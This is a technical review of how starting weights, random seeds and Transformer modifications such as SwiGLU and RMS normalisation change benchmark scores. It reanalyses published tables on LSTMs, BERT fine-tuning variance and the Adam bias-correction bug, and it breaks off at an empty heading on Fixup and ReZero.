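Changing one starting value did about as well as the search. The table compares the LSTM with small random starting weights, the same LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 1, and three other cells. The first three columns give next-symbol accuracy, where higher is better. The last gives test perplexity on Penn Treebank for models with 20 million weights and dropout.

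| Cell | Arithmetic | XML | Penn Treebank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 8.91% | 81.4 |
| LSTM, bias 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 8.95% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 9.07% | 91.7 |
| Best search result (MUT1) | 92.1% | 47.5% | 8.97% | 94.6 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 8.81% | about 100 |

Jozefowicz and colleagues conclude that the bias closes the gap between the LSTM and the GRU. It did so on arithmetic, where the LSTM overtook the GRU, but on XML it closed only a little over half of the gap.

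The claim that a forget-gate bias lets the LSTM catch up with the GRU doesn't really fit the results on text. Accuracy hardly differed between the cells, and the LSTM's perplexity was already 10 points lower than the GRU's without the bias. Adding the bias lowered it by another 1.6 points, or 0.019 nats. In models with 5 million weights, which did not benefit from dropout, the bias changed the loss by 0.001. Removing the forget gate raised the loss by about 0.21 nats, roughly ten times what the bias gained, although Jozefowicz and colleagues describe the gate as relatively unimportant for language modelling.

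The comparison also gave only the LSTM the benefit of a raised initial bias, although the GRU's update gate begins near 0.5 for the same reason as the LSTM's forget gate. When the researchers added dropout and two learning-rate settings for the larger Penn Treebank models, they did not increase the number of random configurations, so they searched each cell's settings less thoroughly than before.

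The paper that introduced the forget gate had already recommended initialising its bias to a positive value, but in 2015 many people who used LSTMs did not know this. Anyone who left the bias at zero could wrongly conclude that an LSTM cannot learn long-range patterns.

### Starting from the identity matrix

If the forget gate matters mainly because it lets the memory pass through unchanged, a network without gates might do the same with the right starting weights. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) tried this in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*. Their network, the IRNN, used ReLU and started with the recurrent matrix W set to the identity matrix, the biases set to zero, and the other weights drawn with a standard deviation of 0.001. At the start of training, each new state is the ReLU of the sum of the old state and a small contribution from the input,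 so with no input the state never changes and the gradient does not fade.

The IRNN's first test was to add two marked numbers in a long sequence. With 100 units each, the IRNN learned about as well as the LSTM at lengths from 150 to 400, using a quarter of the weights. The search found no good setting for the plain tanh network at lengths of 200 or more. The LSTM's best starting bias rose with length, from 1 at 150 steps to 4 at 200 and 300 and 10 at 400. The ln T rule also predicts a rise, though the search tried only biases of 1, 4, 10 and 20.

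The second test was to recognise handwritten digits by reading their 784 pixels one at a time. The IRNN had an error rate of 3% and the LSTM 34%. Le and colleagues were surprised and warned that better tuning might improve the LSTM's result. Raising the forget bias alone did not help, since a bias of 1 beat the three larger values tested.

The language-modelling test used a billion-word collection with a vocabulary of a million words, so its perplexities are not comparable with those on Penn Treebank:

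| Network | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM, 512 units | 68.8 |
| IRNN, 4 layers of 512 units | 69.4 |
| IRNN, 1 layer of 1,024 units | 70.2 |
| Tanh network, 4 layers of 512 units | 71.8 |
| Tanh network, 1 layer of 1,024 units | 72.5 |

The four-layer networks had roughly as many weights as the LSTM. The IRNN closed 2.4 of the 3.0 points between the tanh network and the LSTM, and the remaining 0.6 is 0.009 nats, about the size of seed noise. But the IRNN differs from the tanh network in both its activation function and its starting weights, and the table has no randomly initialised ReLU network to separate their effects.

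In speech recognition the full identity matrix did worse, and training sometimes diverged. Neighbouring pieces of sound are very similar, and a network that keeps adding them up has trouble forgetting. Le and colleagues switched to 0.01 times the identity, which erases nearly everything at each step. With it, the five-layer network misclassified 33.8% of frames, against 36.2% for the LSTM. When both networks processed the sound in both directions, the LSTM did better, at 29.1% against 29.7%. The right starting matrix depends on how long a task needs the network to remember, so it needs tuning like any other hyperparameter.

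### Capacity and ease of training

An architecture can score badly because it cannot represent a good solution or because training fails to find one. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) separated these causes through very heavy tuning, with hundreds to thousands of configurations for each combination of cell, task, depth and size. It used the same kind of Gaussian-process tuner as Melis and colleagues, and compared the plain RNN, the IRNN, the GRU, the LSTM and two new gated cells. The tuner also chose the scale of the initial weights and, for the gated cells, a gate bias between 0 and 6.

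To measure capacity, they made the networks memorise random yes-or-no labels for random inputs. If a network gets a share p of b labels right, it has stored

b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

A network with perfect recall stores b bits, while one that guesses at random stores none. The tuner also chose b, to maximise the number of bits stored. All the cells stored between 3 and 6 bits per weight, about 5 on average. The plain network stored slightly more than the gated ones, and the IRNN stored the least, about 3.5 bits per weight, apparently because of its ReLU activation.

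On text8, a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, all the cells had nearly the same loss when they had the same number of weights. Comparing them at the same number of units, as many papers did, makes the LSTM look better than it is, because it has about four times as many weights per unit as a plain network.

The equality did not hold on two harder tasks, arithmetic and counting open brackets of ten kinds in a string of 175 characters. The plain network and the IRNN did worst at every depth. With one layer they eventually solved both tasks, though on arithmetic their best loss was still falling after more than 2,400 tuning runs. In deep stacks only the gated cells succeeded. Identity initialisation therefore did not replace gates here, even with more tuning than most researchers could do.

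Collins and colleagues also took the best configuration of each one-layer cell on the bracket task and ran it 100 more times. The losses below are multiplied by 1,000:

| Cell | Best loss in the search | Lowest of 100 reruns | Mean of reruns | Reruns that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.6 | 14.1 | 82.1 | 0% |
| IRNN | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 48% |
| GRU | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 1% |
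| LSTM | 0.80 | 0.81 | 2.02 | 0% |

The researchers saw no serious deviation from the original results, but their table looks worse than that. For both the plain network and the LSTM, none of the 100 reruns matched the score found in the search. When the IRNN trained successfully, its loss was lower than the LSTM's, but almost half of its runs failed, which reporting only the best run would have hidden.

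### How much of the starting point survives training

Whether the initial weights affect the final result depends on the training recipe. The clearest evidence comes from image recognition, where *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* tested 25 scales of initial weights with ten seeds each. Under plain gradient descent with a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 did not help. With Adam and two similar optimisers, the range was 4 to 5 points. With a well-tuned standard recipe, it was 0.0 points, and accuracy was the highest in the study.

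A network with two weights, a and b, and output a × b × x shows why initialisation can have a lasting effect. If L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab, very small gradient steps change a at the rate −L′b and b at the rate −L′a. The difference a² − b² then changes at the rate −2aL′b + 2bL′a = 0, so it keeps its initial value throughout training. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks this difference in proportion to e^(−2λt), so the effect of initialisation fades over time. In one set of runs, raising the weight decay fivefold cut the range in accuracy from 17.4 points to less than 1.

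Modern language models normally train with Adam-type optimisers and weight decay, so on this evidence they should mostly forget the scale of their starting weights, but they do keep other traces of initialisation. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, found that most weights in a small Transformer never permanently change sign, because they would have to cross zero and rarely come close. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that a model's internal preferences after training on web text correlated weakly with those it had before training, but strongly enough to identify the seed. Neither result means that the final loss depends on the starting weights, since two random sets of signs can be equally good. How much scores vary between seeds under the same initialisation scheme is a separate question.

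### Initialisation schemes in small Transformers

Initialisation schemes differ little when compared directly in standard Transformers. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 24-layer model on 6 billion tokens from seven different initialisations. The usual scheme, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and smaller values for the weights that write to the model's running state, gave a validation perplexity of 21.68. Copying most of the weights from a Chinese model of the same shape gave the same result. Quadrupling the standard deviation gave 22.20, and the worst scheme, which imitated patterns in the weights of trained models, gave 22.24. The results span 0.026 nats, about three times the seed noise that Kim and colleagues measured for a 300-million-weight model. With only one seed per scheme, the order of the middle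 results is not reliable.

Starting from pretrained weights gave a larger gain. Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Core*, trained a small recurrent model on artificial sequences of nested brackets and tiled its weights to fill a 124-million-weight language model. After training on 2 billion tokens of text, the language model's perplexity was about 4% lower than with the default initialisation, averaged over three seeds. That is about 0.04 nats, or 60% of the Mogrifier's gain over the tuned LSTM. The method does involve some prior training, although on data that contains no language.

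The size of an initialisation effect can also depend on the rest of the architecture. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) drew starting weights with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the layer width. Raising γ from 0.5, which is close to the usual scale, to 1 lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million weights. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the same change lowered it by only 0.003, which is too little to distinguish from seed noise.

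They traced the lost gain to two parts of the architecture, normalisation and attention. Transformers normalise their activations by dividing them by √(mean square + ε), where ε is a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. At width 2,048 and γ = 1, the mean square starts near 0.0000002, so ε dominates and the rescaled values are around 0.15 instead of 1. Lowering ε to 10^(−12) reduced the loss of the large model by about 0.038 with small starting weights, but by only 0.001 with the usual ones. Small starting weights also made the model concentrate more of its attention on the first token. Gated attention, which multiplies the output of each attention unit by a learned gate, counteracts this. It lowered the loss by about 0.047 with small starting weights and by 0.004 with the usual ones. A benchmark of gated attention in this model could therefore show a clear improvement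 or almost none, depending on the starting scale.

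## Random seeds in tagging and fine-tuned BERT

Like the initialisation scheme, the random seed can change a score by changing a model's starting weights. Several groups have measured the seed's effect alone by training one architecture with one configuration many times, changing only the seed. Most worked on tagging and classification, so the scores here are percentages where higher is better. The test sets often hold only a few hundred items.

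### LSTM taggers

A sequence tagger labels each word in a sentence. In named-entity recognition, the labels mark the names of people, places and organisations. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked names that are correct) and recall (the share of true names that the system found).

In 2016, two groups published LSTM taggers for this task. Lample and colleagues reported an F1 of 90.94, and Ma and Hovy reported 91.21 and claimed a significant improvement. The architectures differ mainly in how they process the letters of a word. Ma and Hovy used a convolutional network over three letters at a time, while Lample and colleagues used a small LSTM over the whole word.

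Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran both programs many times and changed only the seed:

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The order reversed, with the typical run of the older system scoring 0.17 points higher. Ma and Hovy's published score was higher than any of the 86 reruns. If the scores are roughly normal, comparing one run of each system would still put Ma and Hovy ahead about 28% of the time. Reimers and Gurevych also tried both ways of reading letters inside their own tagger, all else equal, and found no significant difference on any of five tasks.

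Choosing the run with the best development (validation) score did not reliably select the best run on the test set. Among the 41 runs of the Lample system, the rank correlation between development and test scores was only 0.23. The run with the best development score, 94.44, scored 90.31 on the test set, while the runner-up, with 94.28, scored 91.00.

To see how general this was, Reimers and Gurevych drew 1,830 random configurations of their own tagger and trained each one twice with different seeds. These are the gaps between the two runs, in points:

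| Task | Median gap | 95th percentile | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Short phrases | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Named entities | 0.38 | 1.08 | 2.59 |
| All mentions of entities | 0.72 | 2.10 | 8.23 |
| Events | 0.43 | 1.23 | 1.73 |

If scores are normally distributed, the median gap between two runs is about one standard deviation. The largest gap came from a network that scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with another.

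Some architectural choices did improve results consistently. A tagger's last layer can label each word separately (softmax) or score the whole sequence of labels together (a conditional random field, or CRF). Reimers and Gurevych trained 232 random named-entity configurations with both. The CRF did better in 90.5% of them, with a median gain of 0.66 points. It did worse only on event detection, where a word's label gives almost no information about its neighbour's, as one would expect from how a CRF works. A gain that recurs across hundreds of configurations is much harder to attribute to chance than a gain from a single run.

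### 2,100 fine-tunings of BERT

BERT is a Transformer that Google researchers pretrained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. To fine-tune it for a task, researchers attach a small output layer and continue training the whole network on labelled examples. In the large version, only 2,048 of 340 million weights have random values when fine-tuning starts, so one might expect the seed to matter little.

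Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, tested how random seeds affect fine-tuned BERT on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding benchmarks. The tasks were to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST). One seed controlled the starting weights of the output layer and another controlled the order of the training data. They ran every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data orders on each of the three smaller tasks, and of 15 initialisations and 15 data orders on SST, for 2,100 runs in total. All other settings stayed the same.

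| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3,700 | 2,500 | 8,600 | 67,000 |
| Validation examples | 409 | 277 | 1,043 | 873 |
| Score for always guessing the commonest label | 75 | 53 | 0 | 51 |
| Standard deviation, all runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Average standard deviation, initialisation fixed | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Average standard deviation, data order fixed | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

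The CoLA score is a correlation, here multiplied by 100, and random guessing gives 0. Dodge and colleagues conclude that initial weights and data order contribute about equally to the spread. In the table, however, fixing either one barely reduces it. If the two effects were equal and simply added up, fixing one would cut the MRPC figure from 6.1 to about 4.3, but it fell only to 5.8 or 5.9. Most of the spread therefore comes from how particular weights and data orders combine, or from rounding differences between runs. Kim and colleagues' pretraining runs showed the same pattern.

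The best seeds did better than BERT's published scores and sometimes better than newer models:

| Model | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, two earlier papers | 90.7, 88.0 | 70.0, 70.4 | 62.1, 60.6 | 92.5, 93.2 |
| BERT, best seeds | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 83.8 | 63.6 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 90.9 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| ALBERT | 90.9 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 96.9 |

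With its best random seeds, BERT beat all three newer models on MRPC and beat XLNet on CoLA. These results don't show that BERT is as good as the newer models, because its scores are the best of 625 runs (225 on SST), measured on the same examples used to select the best run. Dodge and colleagues expect that the newer models would also improve with more seeds. On RTE, even BERT's best run scored 6.5 to 12 points below the newer models.

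Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are consistently better than others, and that one initialisation ranked in the top three on all four tasks. They got p-values below 0.05 in all eight tests, but these overstate the evidence because each test compared the best of 25 seeds with the worst, which would differ by chance alone. Since they picked each pair from 300 possible pairs, the threshold should be closer to 0.0002. Under this strict correction, only initialisation on MRPC and data order on SST remain significant.

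### Why small validation sets widen the spread

On RTE, a single validation example accounts for 0.36 percentage points of accuracy. Two trained networks can be equally good at the task in general and still give different answers on individual examples, and with few examples these differences do not average out.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate for tasks with two possible answers, because wherever two runs disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on a share d of n examples, and each is equally likely to be the one that is right. Then

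standard deviation of the gap between two runs = √(d/n)

standard deviation of one run's score = √(d/2n).

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tunings of the same pretrained BERT-Base, the smaller version of BERT, disagreed on 25.7% of examples in RTE, 8.3% in MRPC and 2.9% in SST. With the validation sets above, this much disagreement would produce a spread of about 2.2 points on RTE, 1.0 on MRPC and 0.4 on SST, even if no run were better than any other. That is enough to explain the whole observed spread on SST, but only a third of it on RTE and a sixth on MRPC.

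*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) covers 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-Base and BERT-Large on MRPC, and separates the variance caused by the finite test set from real differences in quality between runs. The standard deviation on the test set was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. The estimated standard deviations with unlimited test examples were 0.21 and 2.08. The finite test set therefore produced over 90% of the variance (the squared standard deviation) for the base model, but only about 14% for the large one. Picking good seeds was nearly useless for the base model, where the top 15% of runs on the validation set beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set.

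Training noise is also different from sampling error, which is the uncertainty from testing on one particular set of examples. For a model with accuracy p on n test examples, the sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.8 points for a model that gets 70% on RTE. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared the sources of variation on five tasks, including BERT on RTE and SST, by varying one source at a time with 200 seeds for each. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. This ranking is for a single model's score. When two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of examples lowers both scores, so part of the sampling error cancels out of the comparison, but the training noise of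 two separate runs does not.

### Optimiser settings as the cause

On MRPC and RTE, the scores in the Dodge experiment formed two clusters, one of successful runs and one of runs that did no better than guessing the most common label. Failed runs accounted for much of the spread.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, investigated why fine-tuning is unstable. Earlier researchers had blamed small training sets, so they cut the training data for three tasks to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. Many runs failed with the usual three epochs. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, no run failed on two of the tasks and only one failed on CoLA. Small datasets had led to failures because they meant fewer training steps.

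In failed runs the loss stayed near 0.693, the value for a coin flip between two answers. Gradients reached the top layers but almost vanished in the lower ones, so most of the network stopped learning. The researchers traced this to the optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and of its square, v:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient²

Each weight then moves by the learning rate times m/√v. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and v recovers much more slowly than m. Standard Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9^t and v by 1 − 0.999^t at step t. BERT's creators left the correction out, and popular software libraries copied them. Without it, every step is too large by the factor

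(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t),

which is 6.5 at step 10, 3.2 at step 100 and 1.3 at step 1,000. Fine-tuning on RTE takes about 470 steps in batches of 16, and the learning rate rises to its peak over the first 47. At that point the factor is 4.6, so a nominal learning rate of 0.00002 acts like 0.00009. On a large dataset, most of the training happens after the error has faded.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues independently reached the same diagnosis in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020). Without the correction, 48% of their 50 runs on RTE scored below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. With it, results varied much less between runs on four small tasks. They list the Dodge experiment among those that used the uncorrected optimiser, so the large standard deviations in that experiment partly reflect a fault in the training recipe.

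Mosbach and colleagues propose restoring the correction and training for 20 epochs instead of three. They compared this with the original recipe and with Mixout, a regularisation method that other researchers had designed to stabilise fine-tuning. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over 25 seeds, with the best run in brackets:

| Task | Original recipe | Mixout | Corrected, 20 epochs |
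|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 ± 4.5 (67.5) | 65.3 ± 7.9 (74.4) | 67.3 ± 2.7 (71.1) |
| MRPC | 84.0 ± 3.9 (91.2) | 87.8 ± 3.8 (91.8) | 90.3 ± 0.8 (91.7) |
| CoLA | 45.6 ± 25.6 (64.6) | 51.9 ± 20.9 (64.0) | 62.1 ± 1.8 (65.3) |

On RTE, the original recipe's mean is below the 53 that comes from always guessing the most common label. Its standard deviation of 4.5 is moderate only because most runs failed in the same way. Mixout would also win a comparison of best runs on RTE and MRPC, although its average is worse on both.

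Some spread remains with the corrected recipe. Mosbach and colleagues attribute it to differences in generalisation, since runs with the same training loss still score differently on new examples. But the spread of 2.7 points on RTE and 0.8 on MRPC is close to the 2.2 and 1.0 that the small validation sets would produce by themselves, so it's hard to tell how much the runs really differ.

Zhang and colleagues also retested several published techniques for stabilising fine-tuning, including Mixout, and found that they helped considerably less once the optimiser and training length were set correctly. The techniques had partly been compensating for a poorly configured baseline.

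### The seed used in pretraining

People who fine-tune BERT usually start from the same pretrained weights, which came from a single random seed. To find out how much that seed matters, Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT-Base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 Google TPU chips. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task.

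On most GLUE tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The training set-up differed slightly, so the seed is not the only possible cause.

The pretraining seed matters more on test data that differs from the training data. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on superficial cues, such as shared words, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on its hard cases varied by nearly 20 points with the pretraining seed. Fine-tuning seeds can have a similar effect. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for this task. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on its development set,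 but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS examples that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Similar benchmark scores therefore do not guarantee that models behave alike.

Sellam and colleagues also offer the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method that accounts for both training noise and sampling error. It randomly resamples the 25 pretraining seeds and the test examples, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average gap between two methods. The p-value is the share of 1,000 repetitions in which the supposed improvement disappears or reverses.

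They applied it to two ways of reducing gender bias by training on text with swapped pronouns. One method pretrains a model from scratch on such text, and the other briefly continues training an existing model on it. Training from scratch lowered the bias measure by 0.064 more than the other method. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which would have suggested a clear improvement, but resampling only the 60 test occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132.

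### Fine-tuned models in 2026

Current language models are far larger than BERT-Base, and most researchers adapt them with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek and tested it on 1,000 questions. Three runs of the same recipe with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change the researchers had been interpreting until then.

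The sampling error was ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the matching standard deviation is 1.7, and the training noise is about 2.5 times as large, somewhat more than the authors' factor of two. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain, and the authors' 95% interval for it is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Nearly all of the spread comes from one bad run. In that run the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting may explain part of the drop. One recipe effect was still detectable despite the noise, a gain of 6.9 points that the authors estimated from 15 separately trained models.

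Other fine-tuning experiments show much less noise. *AQLoRA* (2026) compares two LoRA recipes on a 7-billion-weight model, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.19 points over three seeds. On a smaller model, three runs with the same seed varied about as much as six runs with different seeds (0.24 against 0.25), similar to what Melis and colleagues found in 2017. The same experiments show that three runs can badly mislead, since one recipe's variance appeared to be 71 times the other's after three seeds but was 1.2 times after six.

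Even low noise is a problem when the differences being measured are small. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model's error rate on 1,000 test items fell steadily from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew. One of the drops was statistically significant by the usual test, which considers only the choice of test items. All these runs used seed 42. With three new seeds, the average error was about 4% at every training-set size, with no downward trend.

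Seed noise also depends on the training method, so borrowing an estimate of it from another paper is risky. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports 15 runs each of LoRA and full fine-tuning on a safety-classification task, with standard deviations that differed fivefold. With learning rates fixed in advance, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so the gap between the methods was real. With selected learning rates, every LoRA run came within one point of full fine-tuning's median.

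These failures still occur. *Persuasion Index* (2026) uses RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, as a baseline. Over ten seeds, RoBERTa's accuracy on one dataset averaged 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another dataset, one run did not correctly identify any positive examples.

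## Activation functions and other Transformer modifications under one recipe

Researchers have proposed changes to nearly every part of the Transformer, and each proposal usually comes with its own code and training settings. Teams at Google in 2021 and Tencent in 2026 instead tested dozens of these changes under one recipe, with the same data, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and other hyperparameters for every model. In both studies, most of the changes did not help.

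### Where a change goes in a Transformer block

A Transformer holds one vector for each token, its running state, and updates these vectors in a stack of similar blocks. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both parts of the block compute

new x = x + F(Norm(x)),

where x is the state, F is attention or the feed-forward network, and Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The "x +" is the residual connection, which adds F's output to the state instead of replacing it. Researchers call this order pre-norm. The original Transformer used post-norm, Norm(x + F(x)).

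In attention, each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns a token's scores s into weights that add up to 1,

weight i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …),

and the output is the average of the values under these weights.

The feed-forward network multiplies x by a matrix W, applies an activation function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W2. A new activation function changes only the middle step. The other modifications in this section mostly alter Norm, softmax or the residual connection.

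### ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU

The plain activation functions apply one formula to each number z:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

Swish(z) = z × σ(z).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and σ is the sigmoid from the LSTM equations. The three functions differ mainly near zero. At z = −1 they give 0, −0.16 and −0.27.

A gated network has a third matrix, V, and multiplies two versions of the input entry by entry:

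SwiGLU output = W2 (Swish(W x) ⊙ V x).

GEGLU uses GELU in place of Swish, ReGLU uses ReLU, and GLU uses the sigmoid. The bilinear version has no activation function at all.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested these gates in the feed-forward network. Gating adds a third matrix, which at the same width would mean 50% more weights, and any gain might come from those extra weights. Shazeer cut the width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the count at 4.7 million weights per layer (2 × 768 × 3,072 = 3 × 768 × 2,048). Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that now use SwiGLU, and describes the theory behind it as poorly understood.

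### The 2021 comparison

Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, investigated why so few proposed changes to the Transformer had been widely adopted. Their baseline had 223 million weights, 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, and used pre-norm and ReLU. They trained it and each variant to fill in missing stretches of web text for 524,288 steps, or about 34 billion tokens. They could do only one full run per model, so they measured seed noise with five shorter runs of 65,536 steps each. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, with one exception described below.

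This table shows how each activation function changed the loss relative to ReLU, in nats. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Function | Shazeer, short runs | Shazeer, full run | Narang and colleagues, short runs | Narang and colleagues, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | −0.014 | +0.002 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Swish | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.004 | +0.009 |
| GLU | −0.015 | −0.014 | −0.008 | −0.024 |
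| Bilinear | −0.037 | −0.029 | −0.033 | −0.040 |
| ReGLU | −0.044 | −0.032 | −0.037 | −0.035 |
| GEGLU | −0.055 | −0.044 | −0.052 | −0.046 |
| SwiGLU | −0.053 | −0.041 | −0.055 | −0.049 |

The standard deviations between short runs were 0.003 to 0.010 in the first study and 0.003 to 0.006 in the second. SwiGLU's short-run gain of 0.055 in the second study is 11 times the baseline's standard deviation and about 21 standard errors of the difference, so chance cannot explain it. GELU and Swish gave no useful gain in the full runs. The bilinear network, which has no activation function, got 70–80% of SwiGLU's full-run gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication.

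The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shazeer and Narang and colleagues both used the codebase of T5, Google's text-to-text Transformer, and Shazeer also co-wrote the Narang paper.

The choice between gates matters much less. GEGLU and SwiGLU differ by 0.002 or 0.003 in every column, and their order reverses between the studies. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced Swish in the gate with a curve that peaks at an input of about 0.9 and then falls back to zero. They trained three pairs of models at each of two sizes, with a different seed for each pair and the same starting weights and data order within a pair. At 9 million weights, the new curve lowered the loss in all three pairs, by an average of 0.006. At 30 million, it raised the loss in all three, by an average of 0.004.

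The curve's scale mattered more than its shape. In the main comparison, Ge and colleagues multiplied the new curve by a constant so that its initial outputs matched Swish's in size. Removing that constant lowered the loss at 9 million weights by another 0.024. They also cut off the upper part of the Swish curve in already trained SwiGLU models, which raised the loss by up to 0.96. A trained network can thus depend heavily on a feature that a network trained from scratch can learn to do without.

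### Changes outside the activation function

These are some of the other results from Narang and colleagues. Changes in loss are relative to the baseline, and the full-run column is based on one run per model.

| Model | Weights | Short-run loss | Change, short runs | Change, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223M | 2.182 ± 0.005 | – | – |
| RMS normalisation | 223M | 2.167 ± 0.008 | −0.015 | −0.017 |
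| Switch Transformer | 1,100M | 2.135 ± 0.007 | −0.047 | −0.080 |
| 24 narrower layers on each side | 224M | 2.200 ± 0.007 | +0.018 | +0.005 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217M | 2.220 ± 0.003 | +0.038 | +0.025 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232M | 2.227 ± 0.017 | +0.045 | −0.017 |
| ReZero | 223M | 2.262 ± 0.003 | +0.080 | +0.101 |
| Fixup | 223M | 2.382 ± 0.012 | +0.200 | +0.229 |
| Universal Transformer | 84M | 2.406 ± 0.036 | +0.224 | +0.215 |
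| Same weights in every layer | 65M | 2.497 ± 0.037 | +0.315 | +0.326 |

Only eight of the 51 variants tested lowered the short-run loss by more than 0.010, twice the baseline's standard deviation. Four of these were gated activation functions and one was RMS normalisation. The other three, including the Switch Transformer, had two to five times as many weights but used only some of them for each token.

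RMS normalisation simplifies the usual layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMS normalisation skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Its gain of 0.015 is about 3.6 standard errors, and training also ran 5% faster.

The mixture of softmaxes, which had improved AWD-LSTM on Penn Treebank, was worse than the baseline after 65,536 steps and better after 524,288. It also ran 36% fewer steps per second. Whether it counts as an improvement therefore depends on when training stops and on whether the models are compared at equal steps or equal time.

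The choice of baseline also changed some results. Narang and colleagues repeated most of the study with a weaker baseline, which learned a separate vector for each position in the text instead of using relative distances between tokens. Its short-run loss was 2.245. One version of the Synthesizer, a model that adds a second source of attention weights to the usual one, had a loss 0.045 lower than this baseline's but 0.009 higher than the stronger one's. SwiGLU beat both baselines.

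In the second set of runs, the noise also varied widely between models. The baseline's standard deviation was again 0.005, but it was 0.72 for ReZero and 1.17 for the mixture of softmaxes. Measuring the spread on the baseline alone would have badly understated the uncertainty for these two.

### Fixup and ReZero

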